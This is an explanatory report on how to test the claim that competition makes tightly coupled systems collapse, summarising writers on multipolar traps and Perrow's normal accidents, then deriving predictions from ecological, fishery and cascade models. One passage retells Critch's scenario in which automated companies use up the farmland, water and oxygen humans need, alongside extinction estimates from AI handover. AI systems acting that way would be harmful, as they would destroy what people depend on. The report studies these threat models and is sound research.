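# Does competition make tightly coupled systems collapse? How to test the claim in small multi-agent systems

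## The claim to be tested and the concepts it uses

Several writers on global catastrophic risk hold that a system whose members compete with and depend closely on one another tends to destroy itself. The members may be nations, companies, bacteria or computer programs. These writers usually argue that each member gains by harming the others or using up shared resources. A member that holds back loses ground to those that do not, so the harm grows until the system can no longer withstand it. This pattern has many names, including the multipolar trap, the race to the bottom, the tragedy of the commons and "Moloch". Most of these names cover only the milder idea that competition can leave everyone worse off. This report examines the stronger claim that the system itself collapses.

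In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technological systems have parts so closely connected that small failures will occasionally spread and bring the whole system down, however careful its operators are. This idea and the one about competition could each be true without the other, but they are easily confused when the subject is the collapse of a civilisation. Experimenters can test them separately by building small systems (simulated populations, flasks of microbes, groups of people playing a game, groups of AI agents) and varying competition and close dependence independently. They first need to know exactly what the claim is and what would count as a collapse.

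### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer and speaker on civilisational risk, makes the boldest version of the claim. In Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, he traces every human-made catastrophic risk to two causes, which he calls generator functions. The first is that win-lose games "multiplied by exponential technology self terminate". The second is that people replace living systems, which organise and repair themselves, with built systems, which do not and which become more fragile as they become more interconnected. He says any civilisation that does not address these causes will "inexorably self-terminate".

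Schmachtenberger explained the mechanism in an interview with the podcast Future Thinkers. He argues that the parties to a win-lose game harm each other directly and also harm what they share, through extraction, pollution, war and false information. Technology increases the harm each party can do and helps people make better technology, so the harm grows exponentially until the "playing field", which stays the same size, can no longer absorb it. Earlier civilisations collapsed locally, but because supply chains now span the world, he expects the next collapse to bring down civilisation everywhere.

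In this account, rivalry multiplies the power to do harm, and interconnection belongs to the other generator function. A test that holds the agents' power constant therefore leaves out part of his claim. He also gives no rate or time limit. His historical support is a list of fallen civilisations (the Maya, Mesopotamia, Byzantium, Rome), with no comparison group of rivalrous societies that lasted.

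Kristian Rönn, who wrote the book *The Darwinian Trap*, reaches a similar idea from evolution. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, he describes natural selection as working on anything that varies, survives at different rates because of that variation, and passes its traits on, which includes companies and countries as well as animals. He uses the term "Darwinian demon" for a selection pressure that rewards short-sighted behaviour that has widespread bad consequences. One of his examples is the cod fishery of the Grand Banks. If a crew keeps to its quota while others overfish, the stock is depleted anyway and the crew misses the short-term gain, so every crew has a reason to overfish.

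Rönn (2024), in *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, extends this to life as a whole. He hypothesises that life "inherently carries the seeds of its own destruction" because selection may occasionally favour a trait that helps its bearers for a while and then kills everything, which he calls a kamikaze mutation. He says he does not know how likely the hypothesis is. He also discusses the other side at length, noting that self-interest in markets has created vast wealth and that selection has repeatedly favoured cooperation among genes in a genome, cells in a body and insects in a colony. He asks which pressure wins in the long run.

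Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, focuses on the process rather than the participants. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up, and whoever is in front leads. His dangerous example is competitive pressure to produce. In the main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt to the new economy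 instead of dropping out of it, and the ending is the same each time. He compares the competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps removing slower producers, whoever they are.

If Critch's version is right, replacing one participant or persuading one to behave better should leave the outcome much the same, while changing the rules of interaction should alter it. An experimenter can check this directly. Critch does not think every such process is harmful. For instance, he endorses market-like competition among providers of regulation. His later forecast also does not rest on competition alone. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity dies out by losing control of an early general AI system at about 35 per cent, and added a further 50 per cent for extinction through a gradual handover of industry to machines. He says there that he expects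 this second outcome because "a significant but increasingly powerful fraction of humans" will be content with it.

The most guarded statement of the claim is in *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (Grace et al., 2024), from the research group AI Impacts. It sets out the argument that advanced AI will create or worsen situations, such as arms races, in which interacting agents bring about results against their own interests, and that this will endanger humanity. In one of its examples, shoppers pay little attention to exact prices, which leaves companies some room to treat their staff better than they must. If AI tools compared every price, companies would need the lowest price to survive, and that room would disappear.

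Grace and her co-authors give two counterarguments. First, worse competitive dynamics would make the world worse, but not obviously on a scale that threatens humanity, and they know of no case in which the outcome was that bad. Second, AI might ease such dynamics as readily as worsen them. For example, better information about who is ahead in an arms race can reduce racing, because a race is only worth running if there is some uncertainty about the winner. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a shorter list by the same group, AI Impacts, separates two routes by which competition can harm everyone. In the first, selection spreads whatever behaviour survives well, whether or not anyone chose it. In the second, the stakes are so high that well-meaning parties find that their best strategy endangers all of them, as with nuclear weapons. An experiment may reproduce only one of these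 routes. Bacteria undergo selection, for example, while people in a laboratory game mostly choose their strategies.

The remark about scale concerns the weakest step in the argument, the step from "everyone is worse off" to "the system ends". Rönn describes the fishery as an inefficient Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone although all would gain by changing together. Such a state can last indefinitely. Fish stocks can settle at a low level, and an arms race can settle into an expensive stand-off. Each author therefore needs a further premise to conclude that the system ends. Schmachtenberger adds the growing power to do harm, Rönn adds a fatal trait, and Critch adds the exhaustion of something people cannot live without. Tight coupling is another possible premise, and the main source for it is Perrow.

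### Perrow's claim about accidents

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together the failures produced misleading indications, the staff did what they had been trained to do, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* (2001) turns this into a general theory. No part of a system is perfect, so small failures will always occur. In a complex system, two or more of them will occasionally interact in a way that no designer or operator foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls the result a normal accident because it follows from the structure of the system, though he stresses that such accidents are rare. *Normal Accidents*, a summary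 of Perrow's book by AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, adds that in such settings a major accident becomes more likely the longer the system runs, whatever steps people take to increase safety.

Complexity and coupling vary independently in this theory. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. The only buffers are those that designers built in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because when one component fails and others follow, everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, which is why Perrow thought society might have to abandon some of them.

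Perrow's definition of a normal accident does not include competition. In the pure case, he writes, there is no pressure to produce and nobody does anything seriously wrong. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, requires that everyone tries hard to play safe, so he does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management failures. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) presents the financial crisis of 2008 as the accident of a complex and tightly coupled industry. Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, objects that key people knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and the public, and that complexity and coupling only made the deception easier and the damage wider. By his definition, a collapse caused by competitive corner-cutting is not a normal accident, so evidence for his theory does not by itself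 support Schmachtenberger's.

Perrow gives competition a role outside the definition. Global competition, privatisation and deregulation push operators to run plants hotter, faster and bigger, which increases the number of small failures that might interact. This comes close to the combined claim, but his history of American industry suggests the opposite. The textile mills of New England were large, integrated and efficient, and a downturn, a fire or a flood could ruin them. An industry of the same size around Philadelphia consisted of small independent firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Competition among many separate producers can evidently coexist with loose coupling, and on Perrow's account consolidation is what tightens the coupling.

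Perrow also limits the theory to single hard-wired systems, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, which may have only loose links to other systems. When the year 2000 date change caused many computer failures that stayed isolated, he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

### Agents, competition, coupling and reserve

An agent is anything in the system that acts on its own behalf, such as an organism, a person, a firm or a program. On a street where a dozen cafés all buy their bread from one bakery, each café is an agent. The street is a complex adaptive system, meaning a system of many agents that change their behaviour in response to one another. When one café cuts the price of lunch, its neighbours change their menus or opening hours, and the first café then has to respond. Perrow's "complexity", by contrast, means that parts can interact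 in ways nobody expected, as the valves and pumps of a nuclear plant can, even though they don't adapt.

Agents compete when one agent's gain reduces what another can get. Two neighbouring cafés compete because an office worker who buys lunch in one does not buy it in the other. Competition does not require ill will or even awareness, so two strains of bacteria that feed on the same sugar also compete. It also varies in strength. If most customers never consider going anywhere else, the cafés compete only weakly, whatever their owners feel about each other.

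Coupling is how strongly and how fast a change in one agent's state changes another's. The coupling between the bakery and the cafés is tight if the oven fails at dawn and the cafés have nothing to sell by noon, and loose if they can easily buy bread elsewhere. A reserve is spare capacity that an agent keeps to absorb a disturbance, and keeping it lowers the agent's current performance. For example, bread in a freezer is a reserve, but the freezer uses space and electricity even when the oven works.

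A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each failure causes the next. For example, one café runs out of bread and closes, its customers go to the café next door, and the extra demand makes that café run out and close too. If a dozen cafés close at the same moment because the oven they share breaks, that is a single failure affecting all of them, not a cascade. An experimenter who counts closures without recording their order cannot distinguish the two cases.

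Competition and coupling are separate concepts, but outside the laboratory competition may well tighten coupling. A café without a freezer can undercut a café that pays for one. If the owners respond by getting rid of their freezers, the whole street comes to depend on each morning's delivery, though nobody wanted that. Perrow notes that engineers often choose tight coupling because it is the cheapest and fastest way to operate. Critch adds that tight links tend to need further tight links to patch the problems they create, so he regards the building of a tightly coupled system as itself an agent-agnostic process. This complicates a test. If competition does its damage mainly by reducing reserves, fixing the reserves by rule blocks the mechanism being studied. Letting the agents choose their reserves avoids this problem but allows competition to change the coupling.

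### Three kinds of collapse

Total collapse means the loss of every agent or of the shared resource they all depend on. On the café street, for example, it would mean that every café closes permanently. A shared resource is a stock or service that all the agents use and can exhaust, such as a fishing ground.

In a functional collapse, the agents survive, but the system's output falls below a level the experimenter set in advance and stays there. For example, the cafés are open but sell a tenth of the lunches they used to. Requiring output to stay low excludes ordinary bad weeks and accidents from which the system recovers.

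Reduction to one winner means that one agent survives or takes everything while the system keeps working. For example, one café buys out the other eleven and serves as many lunches as all twelve did before. American railways moved far toward this outcome while the trains kept running. Perrow counts hundreds of companies in the mid-nineteenth century and only four by 1910.

These outcomes need to be kept separate because competition leads to a single winner in many settings where nothing else goes wrong. An experimenter who counts a single winner as collapse will find many collapses but learn little about self-destruction. The sources also differ in which outcome they describe. Schmachtenberger and Rönn mean total collapse. The underpaid workers in the AI Impacts example live in a system that has not collapsed in any of these senses. Critch's story is harder to classify because the humans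 are gone but the companies keep producing. It is a total collapse if only humans count as agents and no collapse if only companies do, so an experimenter has to list the agents before the first trial.

### Why small systems

This claim is hard to test against history because rivalry, powerful technology and close interdependence have grown up together, so we cannot separate their effects. Researchers also study collapses more than survivals. Perrow makes this complaint about accident investigators, who blame a disaster on conditions A and B while no one looks at the plants that had both conditions and no disaster. Lists of fallen empires similarly leave out the empires that faced the same conditions and survived.

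An experimenter can repeat a small system many times, and each run, meaning one complete and independent trial of the whole system, counts as one case. The experimenter can also manipulate small systems, for instance by making competition strong while keeping coupling loose, which history may seldom provide. They can be left to run to the end, even if they collapse, which nobody could responsibly do with a banking system or a fishery. In the discussion below Rönn's essay on fragility, a reply apparently written by Rönn recommends "detailed evolutionary simulations" for much the same reason, since they include the worlds that died out. But a flask or a game leaves out most of what a civilisation contains, including much that might save it.

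### Four readings of the claim

"Competition makes tightly coupled systems collapse" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would count against each. Suppose that an experimenter builds systems of four sorts, fixes one definition of collapse and one length of run, and records the share of runs that collapse:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Weak competition | a | c |
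| Strong competition | b | d |

The weakest reading is that competition raises the chance of collapse, so that b is larger than a and d is larger than c. The argument from AI Impacts fails unless roughly this much is true. Finding that strongly competitive systems collapse no more often than the others would count against this reading, provided there were enough runs to detect a difference large enough to matter. They might even collapse less often, because rivals can stand in for each other, as the Philadelphia mills did, and customers of a failed café can buy lunch from another one.

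On another reading, coupling is responsible for collapse, so c is larger than a, and d is larger than b. This is Perrow's idea without his condition about complexity, and it could hold in a system without any competition. Loosely coupled systems that collapse just as often as tightly coupled ones would be evidence against it. That is a real possibility because a close link can carry help as well as harm, as when a café borrows bread from neighbours it is on good terms with.

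On the joint reading, competition and tight coupling together raise the risk of collapse by more than the sum of their separate effects. This means that d − c is larger than b − a. The difference between these two quantities is the interaction effect, which measures how much the effect of competition depends on the level of coupling. If a is 5 per cent, b is 15, c is 25 and d is 35, competition adds ten percentage points at either level of coupling and there is no interaction. If d is 70 instead, competition adds ten points under loose coupling and 45 under tight coupling. It would count against the joint reading if competition added no more points under tight coupling than under loose coupling. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the measure. If a, b, c and d are 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, competition doubles the risk at both levels of coupling, so there is an interaction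 in percentage points but not in ratios. An experimenter who chooses the measure after seeing the results can therefore often get the answer they want.

On the strongest reading, which is Schmachtenberger's, collapse is the usual outcome, so d is above one half. Whether it is depends heavily on how long the systems run. A system with a constant 1 per cent chance of collapse each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Over unlimited time, any constant risk ends in collapse, and "inexorably" then applies to monopolies as much as to rivals. The claim is therefore trivial unless it sets a deadline, and it fails if most of the competitive, tightly coupled systems are still running at that deadline. A high d is not enough to confirm the claim either, because if a is just as high, competition and coupling are not the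 reason that collapse is usual.

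## Deriving predictions from models of competition

Researchers can use mathematical models to predict what might happen in a flask or a game before they set it up. The standard models of competition are simple enough to work through by hand. Doing so shows which of the three kinds of collapse competition tends to produce, and what must be added to a model before it produces the others.

### Competitors that hold each other back

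Ecologists use the Lotka–Volterra competition model for species that live on the same food. Let Nᵢ be the size of agent i, such as the number of bacteria in a strain or the daily sales of a café. If all n agents are alike, each changes at the rate

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(1 − Nᵢ − aΣNⱼ)

where the sum covers all the other agents. In these units, an agent on its own grows to size 1 and stops. The number a measures competition. At a = 0 the agents do not affect each other, and at a = 1 a rival gets in an agent's way as much as the agent gets in its own.

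If all the agents settle at the same size N, the bracketed term must be zero, so 1 = N + (n − 1)aN, which gives N = 1/(1 + (n − 1)a). With five agents and a = 0.5, each settles at 1/3.

Whether they stay there depends on what happens when one gets slightly ahead. The bracket is an agent's growth rate per unit of size. Subtracting agent j's bracket from agent i's leaves (a − 1)(Nᵢ − Nⱼ), because everything else cancels. However many agents there are, the larger of any two therefore grows more slowly if a is below 1, which closes the gap, and faster if a is above 1. For example, if a = 2 and two agents have sizes 0.35 and 0.30, the larger grows at a rate of 0.05 per unit of size and the smaller does not grow. As the larger one grows, the smaller starts to shrink and continues until it is gone.

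Competition above this level therefore leads to one winner, whose only advantage was a head start. Bacteria can behave this way too. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* (Wright and Vetsigian, 2016) found that the most abundant strain could often exclude the others. Total collapse cannot happen in this model, because when every agent is small, every bracket is close to 1 and they all grow.

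Functional collapse is less clear-cut. The combined size of five agents is 5 at a = 0, about 1.67 at a = 0.5 and 1 at a = 1, and it ends at 1 for any higher a. An experimenter who defines functional collapse as output below a quarter of the level without competition would record a collapse at a = 1. But output is lower there because the agents share one food supply instead of having five separate ones, not because they have damaged anything. A fair comparison has to keep the total food supply the same.

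### Harvesters of a shared stock

Total collapse requires something the agents can destroy. Suppose n harvesters fish the same stock, of size x. Without fishing, the stock grows at rate x(1 − x), so it settles at 1. Each harvester chooses an effort eᵢ, catches eᵢx, sells the catch at a price of 1 and pays a cost c for each unit of effort.

If the total effort is E, the stock settles where growth equals catch, at x = 1 − E. Each harvester's long-run profit is then eᵢ(1 − E − c). A harvester who raises effort slightly gains 1 − E − c on the extra unit but loses eᵢ, because the smaller stock reduces the catch from all the effort already in use. The harvester stops where the two are equal. All the harvesters are alike, so each chooses e = (1 − c)/(n + 1), and the stock settles at

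x = (1 + nc)/(n + 1)

With c = 0.1, one harvester leaves a stock of 0.55, while five leave 0.25 because each counts only the damage to its own catch. The five together earn about 0.11, compared with 0.20 for a single harvester, so competition makes them worse off. But the fishery survives, and its catch falls only from about 0.25 to 0.19. Rönn describes this kind of inefficient but lasting state. Even with an unlimited number of harvesters, the stock would not fall below c, because at that level fishing is no longer profitable.

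The model predicts collapse only with a further assumption. Suppose that a stock below 0.2 cannot recover, perhaps because the remaining fish are too scattered to breed. Eight harvesters bring the stock down to exactly 0.2 and nine bring it to 0.19, so the fishery collapses once n exceeds 8. If the threshold were 0.08, which is below the cost of fishing, no number of harvesters would destroy the stock. The formula predicts only how far competition lowers the stock, and whether the stock can recover from that level depends on the biology of the fish.

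The model can also represent Schmachtenberger's premise about technology, because better boats and sonar lower c, the cost of fishing. Five harvesters leave a stock of 0.25 at c = 0.1, but push it below 0.2, the point of no recovery, once c falls below 0.04. However low c falls, a single harvester never takes the stock below 0.5, and four never take it below 0.2. In this model, cheaper fishing destroys the stock only when five or more harvesters compete for it.

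These results depend on what the harvesters know and care about. The harvesters here take into account the long-run size of the stock, but not the point past which it cannot recover. If ten harvesters knew that a total effort above 0.8 would kill the stock, they could settle at 0.08 each. None would gain by fishing less, and fishing more would end the fishery. The stock would survive, but so close to that point that one bad breeding season could destroy it. Harvesters who care only about today's catch would do more damage. Even one of them, fishing alone, would keep adding effort until the stock fell to 0.1, so competition would not be the cause. An experiment with a shared resource therefore needs a treatment with a single harvester, and the experimenter has to decide what to tell participants about the point past which the stock cannot recover.

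### May's criterion for stability

Neither model separates competition from coupling. In the Lotka–Volterra model, the parameter a measures both. In the fishery, giving each harvester a private pond would loosen the coupling but also end the competition. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May published a result about all kinds of coupling, both helpful and harmful.

May imagined a set of species resting at an equilibrium and asked whether they would return to it after a small disturbance. He linked them at random and found that a large system is almost certainly stable if

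σ√(nC) < d

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is larger than d. Here n is the number of species. C, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another. An interaction strength is how much a small rise in one species changes the growth of another. The strengths vary around zero, so help and harm are equally likely, and σ is their standard deviation. Finally, d is self-regulation, the rate at which a species would return to its own level if the others did not change. Jacquet et al. (2016) describe d as the strength of competition within a species, so one form of competition is on the stabilising side of the formula.

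The square root appears because random effects partly cancel. Each species is affected by about nC others, some pushing it up and some down, and the typical size of the summed effect grows with the square root of their number. To derive the criterion exactly, one writes all the strengths in a table, or matrix, and calculates its eigenvalues, which measure how fast each pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) plot the eigenvalues of a large random system as points filling a circle centred at −d with radius σ√(nC). Some disturbance grows if the circle crosses zero.

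When σ = 0.4, C = 1 and d = 1, the left side is 0.89 for five agents, which is below 1, so the formula predicts stability. For ten agents the left side is 1.26, so the formula predicts instability, even though no individual link has become stronger.

Self-regulation (d) is the closest term in the formula to a reserve, because it measures how well an agent absorbs a disturbance by itself. If competition led the five agents to cut their reserves, as the café owners did by getting rid of their freezers, and d fell from 1 to 0.8, the system would become unstable even with the same links. But May's model treats d as fixed, so an experimenter would have to show separately that competition lowers it.

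### Why five or ten agents show no sharp boundary

May was following up computer trials that Mark Gardner and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, had generated random systems of two to ten variables, with each variable stable on its own, and checked whether the whole system was stable. When every variable affected every other, 75 per cent of the two-variable systems were stable. The share fell to 55 per cent with three variables, 33 with four, 25 with five and 6 with six. These estimates come from modest samples (he tested 36 systems of five variables, for example), but the decline is clearly gradual.

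May's formula would have misclassified many of these systems. Gardner's interactions had a standard deviation of about 0.6 and his average self-regulation was 0.55, so the formula predicts that all the fully connected systems are unstable, including the pairs. It fails here because it describes averages over many links. Five agents have only 20 links between them, so one or two unusually strong or weak links can determine whether the system is stable. This variation averages out over the 9,900 links between a hundred agents.

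The boundary was already much sharper with ten variables. None of Gardner's ten-variable systems was stable when 86 per cent of the possible links were missing, and all were stable when 88 per cent were missing. He could test few systems of this size because each took more than a minute on the computers of the time, so the exact position of the boundary is uncertain.

In an experiment with five or ten agents, the share of unstable systems should therefore rise slowly as coupling tightens, and a slow rise would not count against May's model. The experimenter also has to draw new links for each run. Chance enters the model only when the links are drawn, so repeating a run with the same links would give the same result.

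The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. Using Gardner and Ashby's figures, May compared two ways of linking 12 species. With 15 per cent of the possible links spread at random, the system was almost never stable. With the same number of links confined to three separate groups of four, it was stable 35 per cent of the time. The whole system is stable only if all three groups are. Each group is stable about 70 per cent of the time, and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.35. Dividing a system into separate groups can thus make it more likely to be stable, even without weakening the links inside each group.

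### Why instability is not yet collapse

An unstable system moves away from its equilibrium, but May's criterion does not predict where it goes. Allesina and Tang point out that this kind of analysis describes only behaviour near the equilibrium, while ecologists believe that many natural systems operate far from any steady state. A system that leaves its equilibrium may lose a species and settle down without it, or fluctuate indefinitely without losing any. The criterion also does not describe how one failure causes the next; that requires a model of cascades.

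In the Lotka–Volterra model with five agents and a = 2, the agents can in principle coexist at a size of 1/9 each, for a combined size of about 0.56. This equilibrium is unstable, so once one agent gets ahead, the other four die out and the winner grows to size 1. The system's combined size is then 80 per cent larger than it was at the equilibrium.

### Whether competition stabilises or destabilises

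May's random links mix competition with other relations. Allesina and Tang worked out what happens when all the pairs are of one type. In a mutualistic pair each species helps the other, in a competitive pair each harms the other, and in a predator–prey pair one gains while the other loses. They generated 1,000 random systems at each size and looked for the largest size at which at least half were stable. In the results below, one species in ten affects any given species directly and d = 1:

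| Type of interaction | Largest size with looser coupling (σ = 0.25) | Largest size with tighter coupling (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | 41 | 16 |
| Equal mixture of mutualism and competition | 58 | 17 |
| Competition | 62 | 17 |
| Random | 168 | 50 |
| Predator–prey | 1,201 | 314 |

Allesina and Tang call competitive interactions destabilising, which is true relative to random or predator–prey interactions. Coyte, Schluter and Foster (2015), in *The ecology of the microbiome*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They modelled the microbes in the human gut and found that cooperative networks could be efficient but were often unstable. Competition could stabilise such a network by damping it, so a host may benefit when its microbes compete.

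Much of this disagreement is about what competition is compared with. Coyte and colleagues compare it with cooperation, and in Allesina and Tang's results, too, competitive systems can be larger than mutualistic ones before they become unstable. With looser coupling, the limit is 62 species for competitive systems and 41 for mutualistic ones, but with tighter coupling the limits are 17 and 16. Experimenters testing whether competition destabilises a system therefore need to specify whether agents in the comparison group cooperate, exploit one another or interact less.

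The difference is easiest to explain when all links are equally strong. Suppose five agents each have d = 1 and every link has strength 0.5. If the links are helpful and all five agents rise slightly, each gets a push of 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the others. This is twice as much as self-regulation removes, so the rise grows. A shared fall grows in the same way. If the links are harmful, a shared rise produces a push back down, and a disturbance can grow only if one agent rises while another falls. Self-regulation prevents this for any number of agents if link strength is below 1, as it is here. The Lotka–Volterra model has the same condition, a below 1.

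When equally strong competitive links become unstable, the agents therefore move apart, which tends to produce one winner. When equally strong cooperative links become unstable, the agents move together, so they tend to boom or crash together. This reasoning suggests that total collapse is more likely among agents that depend on each other's success than among rivals, unless the rivals also share something they can destroy.

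Real links are unequal, so competitive systems also become unstable as they grow. In the preprint of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) conjectured that loops of three or more species explain why competitive systems can grow larger than mutualistic ones before this happens. If A harms B, B harms C and C harms A, then a rise in A lowers B, which raises C, which lowers A again. If each species helps the next instead, a rise in A leads to a further rise in A.

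It is also unclear how often the cooperative case occurs among microbes. The review *Transitioning from Microbiome Composition to Microbial Community Interactions* cites studies suggesting that at least 86 per cent of interactions between strains or species are competitive. If so, competition is normal in many microbial communities, and anyone who claims that competition destroys communities would have to explain why so many competitive ones exist.

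May's criterion and the Lotka–Volterra model treat the effect of one species on another as direct. Butler and O’Dwyer (2018), in *Stability criteria for complex microbial communities*, instead modelled the resources that microbes consume and produce. If the microbes only consume resources, any equilibrium at which they all survive is stable to small disturbances. If they also feed on each other's products (cross-feeding), stability is no longer guaranteed. *Stability criteria for the consumption and exchange of essential resources*, a later study, found two conditions that together are enough for stability when microbes exchange resources. One is that their interactions are reciprocal.

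This result differs from the fishery, where pure consumers destroyed their resource, because Butler and O'Dwyer's microbes live mainly on non-living resources, such as sugar, which do not need to breed. The fishery had a point of no recovery because fish do need to breed. An experiment that supplies food at a fixed rate therefore rules out one of the main routes to total collapse.

### What the models predict when competition and coupling vary

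The coupling reading of the claim also fails for some types of interaction. Allesina and Tang found that predator–prey systems can be stable at any size if the links within each pair are strong enough. They held σ fixed, so this means fewer weak links, not an increase in the strength of every link. Weak links made predator–prey systems less stable but made competitive and mutualistic ones more stable.

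Allesina and Tang's results also give a rough test of the joint reading, because they vary the type of interaction and the strength of coupling separately. Their random systems can serve as the case of weak competition, since only about a quarter of the interacting pairs compete when every species affects every other. With 30 species, these systems are usually stable at both levels of coupling. Purely competitive systems of the same size are usually stable with looser coupling and usually unstable with tighter coupling. In this comparison, most systems are unstable only when strong competition and tight coupling are combined. The joint reading predicts this pattern, but for collapse rather than instability.

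At a size of 100, the pattern reverses. With looser coupling, random systems are still usually stable but competitive ones are not. With tighter coupling, both types are usually unstable, so competition makes a large difference only when coupling is looser. The same rule applies at both sizes, but the systems' distance from the stability boundary has changed. An experiment with one system size and two levels of coupling could therefore find an interaction in either direction, depending on where its four treatments fell relative to that boundary.

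## Deriving predictions from models of cascading failure

In models of cascading failure, each agent has a limit. One agent fails, and we calculate which others then exceed their limits. The simplest useful version has four agents and needs only arithmetic.

### Four agents and ten agents

Suppose four cafés each have a load of 1 (their usual number of customers) and a capacity of 1.3. When one closes, a fraction q of its customers go to the other three in equal numbers, and the rest go home. Each remaining café then has a load of 1 + q/3. If q is above 0.9, this exceeds 1.3 and all three close. The fraction q measures coupling, from 0, where a closure affects no other café, to 1, where the remaining cafés take all of the closed café's customers.

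Ten cafés with the same capacity can survive any single closure, because the other nine share the load and each reaches 1.11 at most. But a first closure is more likely with more cafés. If each café closes by itself with probability 0.02, independently of the others, the chance of at least one closure is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, with four cafés. With ten it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

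The larger group therefore has more failures but fewer collapses. At q = 1, any closure brings down a group of four, so the chance of total collapse is also about 8 per cent. A group of ten survives two simultaneous closures, which raise the load on each of the others to 1.25. Three closures raise it to 1.43 and bring down the group, but the chance of three or more is 0.09 per cent. Much of this advantage would disappear if one event, such as a power cut, could close several cafés at once.

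### How competition could remove the reserve

This example doesn't include competition, but competition could affect how much spare capacity the cafés keep. Capacity costs money, so a café that cuts it from 1.5 to 1.3 can charge less than its rivals. At q = 1, four cafés with a capacity of 1.5 survive any single closure, because the load on the others rises only to 1.33. It takes at least two closures to bring down the group, and the chance of that is 0.23 per cent. If all four cafés cut their capacity to 1.3, one closure is enough, and the chance of collapse rises to 7.8 per cent.

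Most of this increase comes from the first café to cut capacity. If only one café has cut and a rival closes, the café that cut closes next. The last two then face a load of 2 each and close as well. This one cut raises the chance of total collapse from 0.23 to 5.9 per cent. A second café's cut raises it to 7.8 per cent, and further cuts make no difference.

Each cut also makes the next one easier to justify. The first café to cut raises its own chance of closing from 2.1 to 7.8 per cent, so it will cut only if the savings and extra customers are worth that risk. The second raises its own chance only from 5.9 to 7.8 per cent. The third and fourth add nothing to their own risk by cutting, because their reserves no longer protect them. This doesn't show that competing agents will cut their reserves, but a simulation can test whether they do by letting the reserves evolve.

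If strong competition does lower capacity from 1.5 to 1.3, the example gives a chance of total collapse for each of the four combinations of competition and coupling:

| | Loose coupling (q = 0.4) | Tight coupling (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak competition (capacity 1.5) | 0.003% | 0.23% |
| Strong competition (capacity 1.3) | 0.23% | 7.8% |

Competition adds about 0.23 percentage points to the risk under loose coupling and 7.5 under tight coupling, as the joint reading of the claim predicts. The relative increase is larger under loose coupling, where competition multiplies the risk by about 74, compared with 33 under tight coupling.

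### When more links spread failure and when they contain it

In the café example, every agent affects every other. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied agents that each respond only to the few agents they are linked to, called their neighbours. An agent switches permanently, for example by adopting a new technology or failing, once the fraction of its neighbours that have switched reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.18, one switched neighbour tips an agent with five neighbours (1/5 = 0.20) but not an agent with six (1/6 ≈ 0.17). Watts calls agents that a single neighbour can tip vulnerable. In a very large network, one switch can start a huge cascade only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that covers a sizeable share of the network.

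Large cascades occur only when agents have enough links for a cascade to keep spreading, but not so many that most agents are too hard to tip. In one set of Watts's simulations, these limits were averages of about one and six links per agent. Near the upper limit, only one shock in 1,000 trials caused a large cascade, and it spread through the entire network. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an experimenter who ran this system 100 times would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no large cascade.

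Ten agents are enough to show the effect. Suppose each agent switches once at least 0.18 of its neighbours have switched. If the agents are arranged in a ring and each has two neighbours, one switch leads all the others to switch. If every agent is linked to all nine others, one switch affects only a ninth of each agent's neighbours, which is below the threshold, so no other agent switches. Adding links in this model makes each link weaker, so experimenters should vary the number of links separately from their strength.

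In *Contagion in financial networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2010) reached a similar conclusion about banks. They describe financial systems as robust yet fragile, because contagion may be unlikely but can spread extremely widely once it starts. Suppose a bank has lent 20 in equal parts to other banks and has capital of 4 to absorb losses. If it has four borrowers, one default costs it 5 and it fails, but if it has six, one default costs it 3.3 and it survives. This assumes that a lender loses everything a failed bank owed it. According to *Contagion in financial systems* (2017), Gai and Kapadia's model makes the same assumption.

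The review *Systemic Risk* (2019) explains that as banks gain links, the probability of contagion in the model first rises and then falls, but a contagion that does start wipes out most of the system. Gai and Kapadia conclude that people should not have relied on the system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 as a guide to its future resilience. Similarly, when the systems in an experimental treatment survive every run, experimenters should not assume that they would survive further runs.

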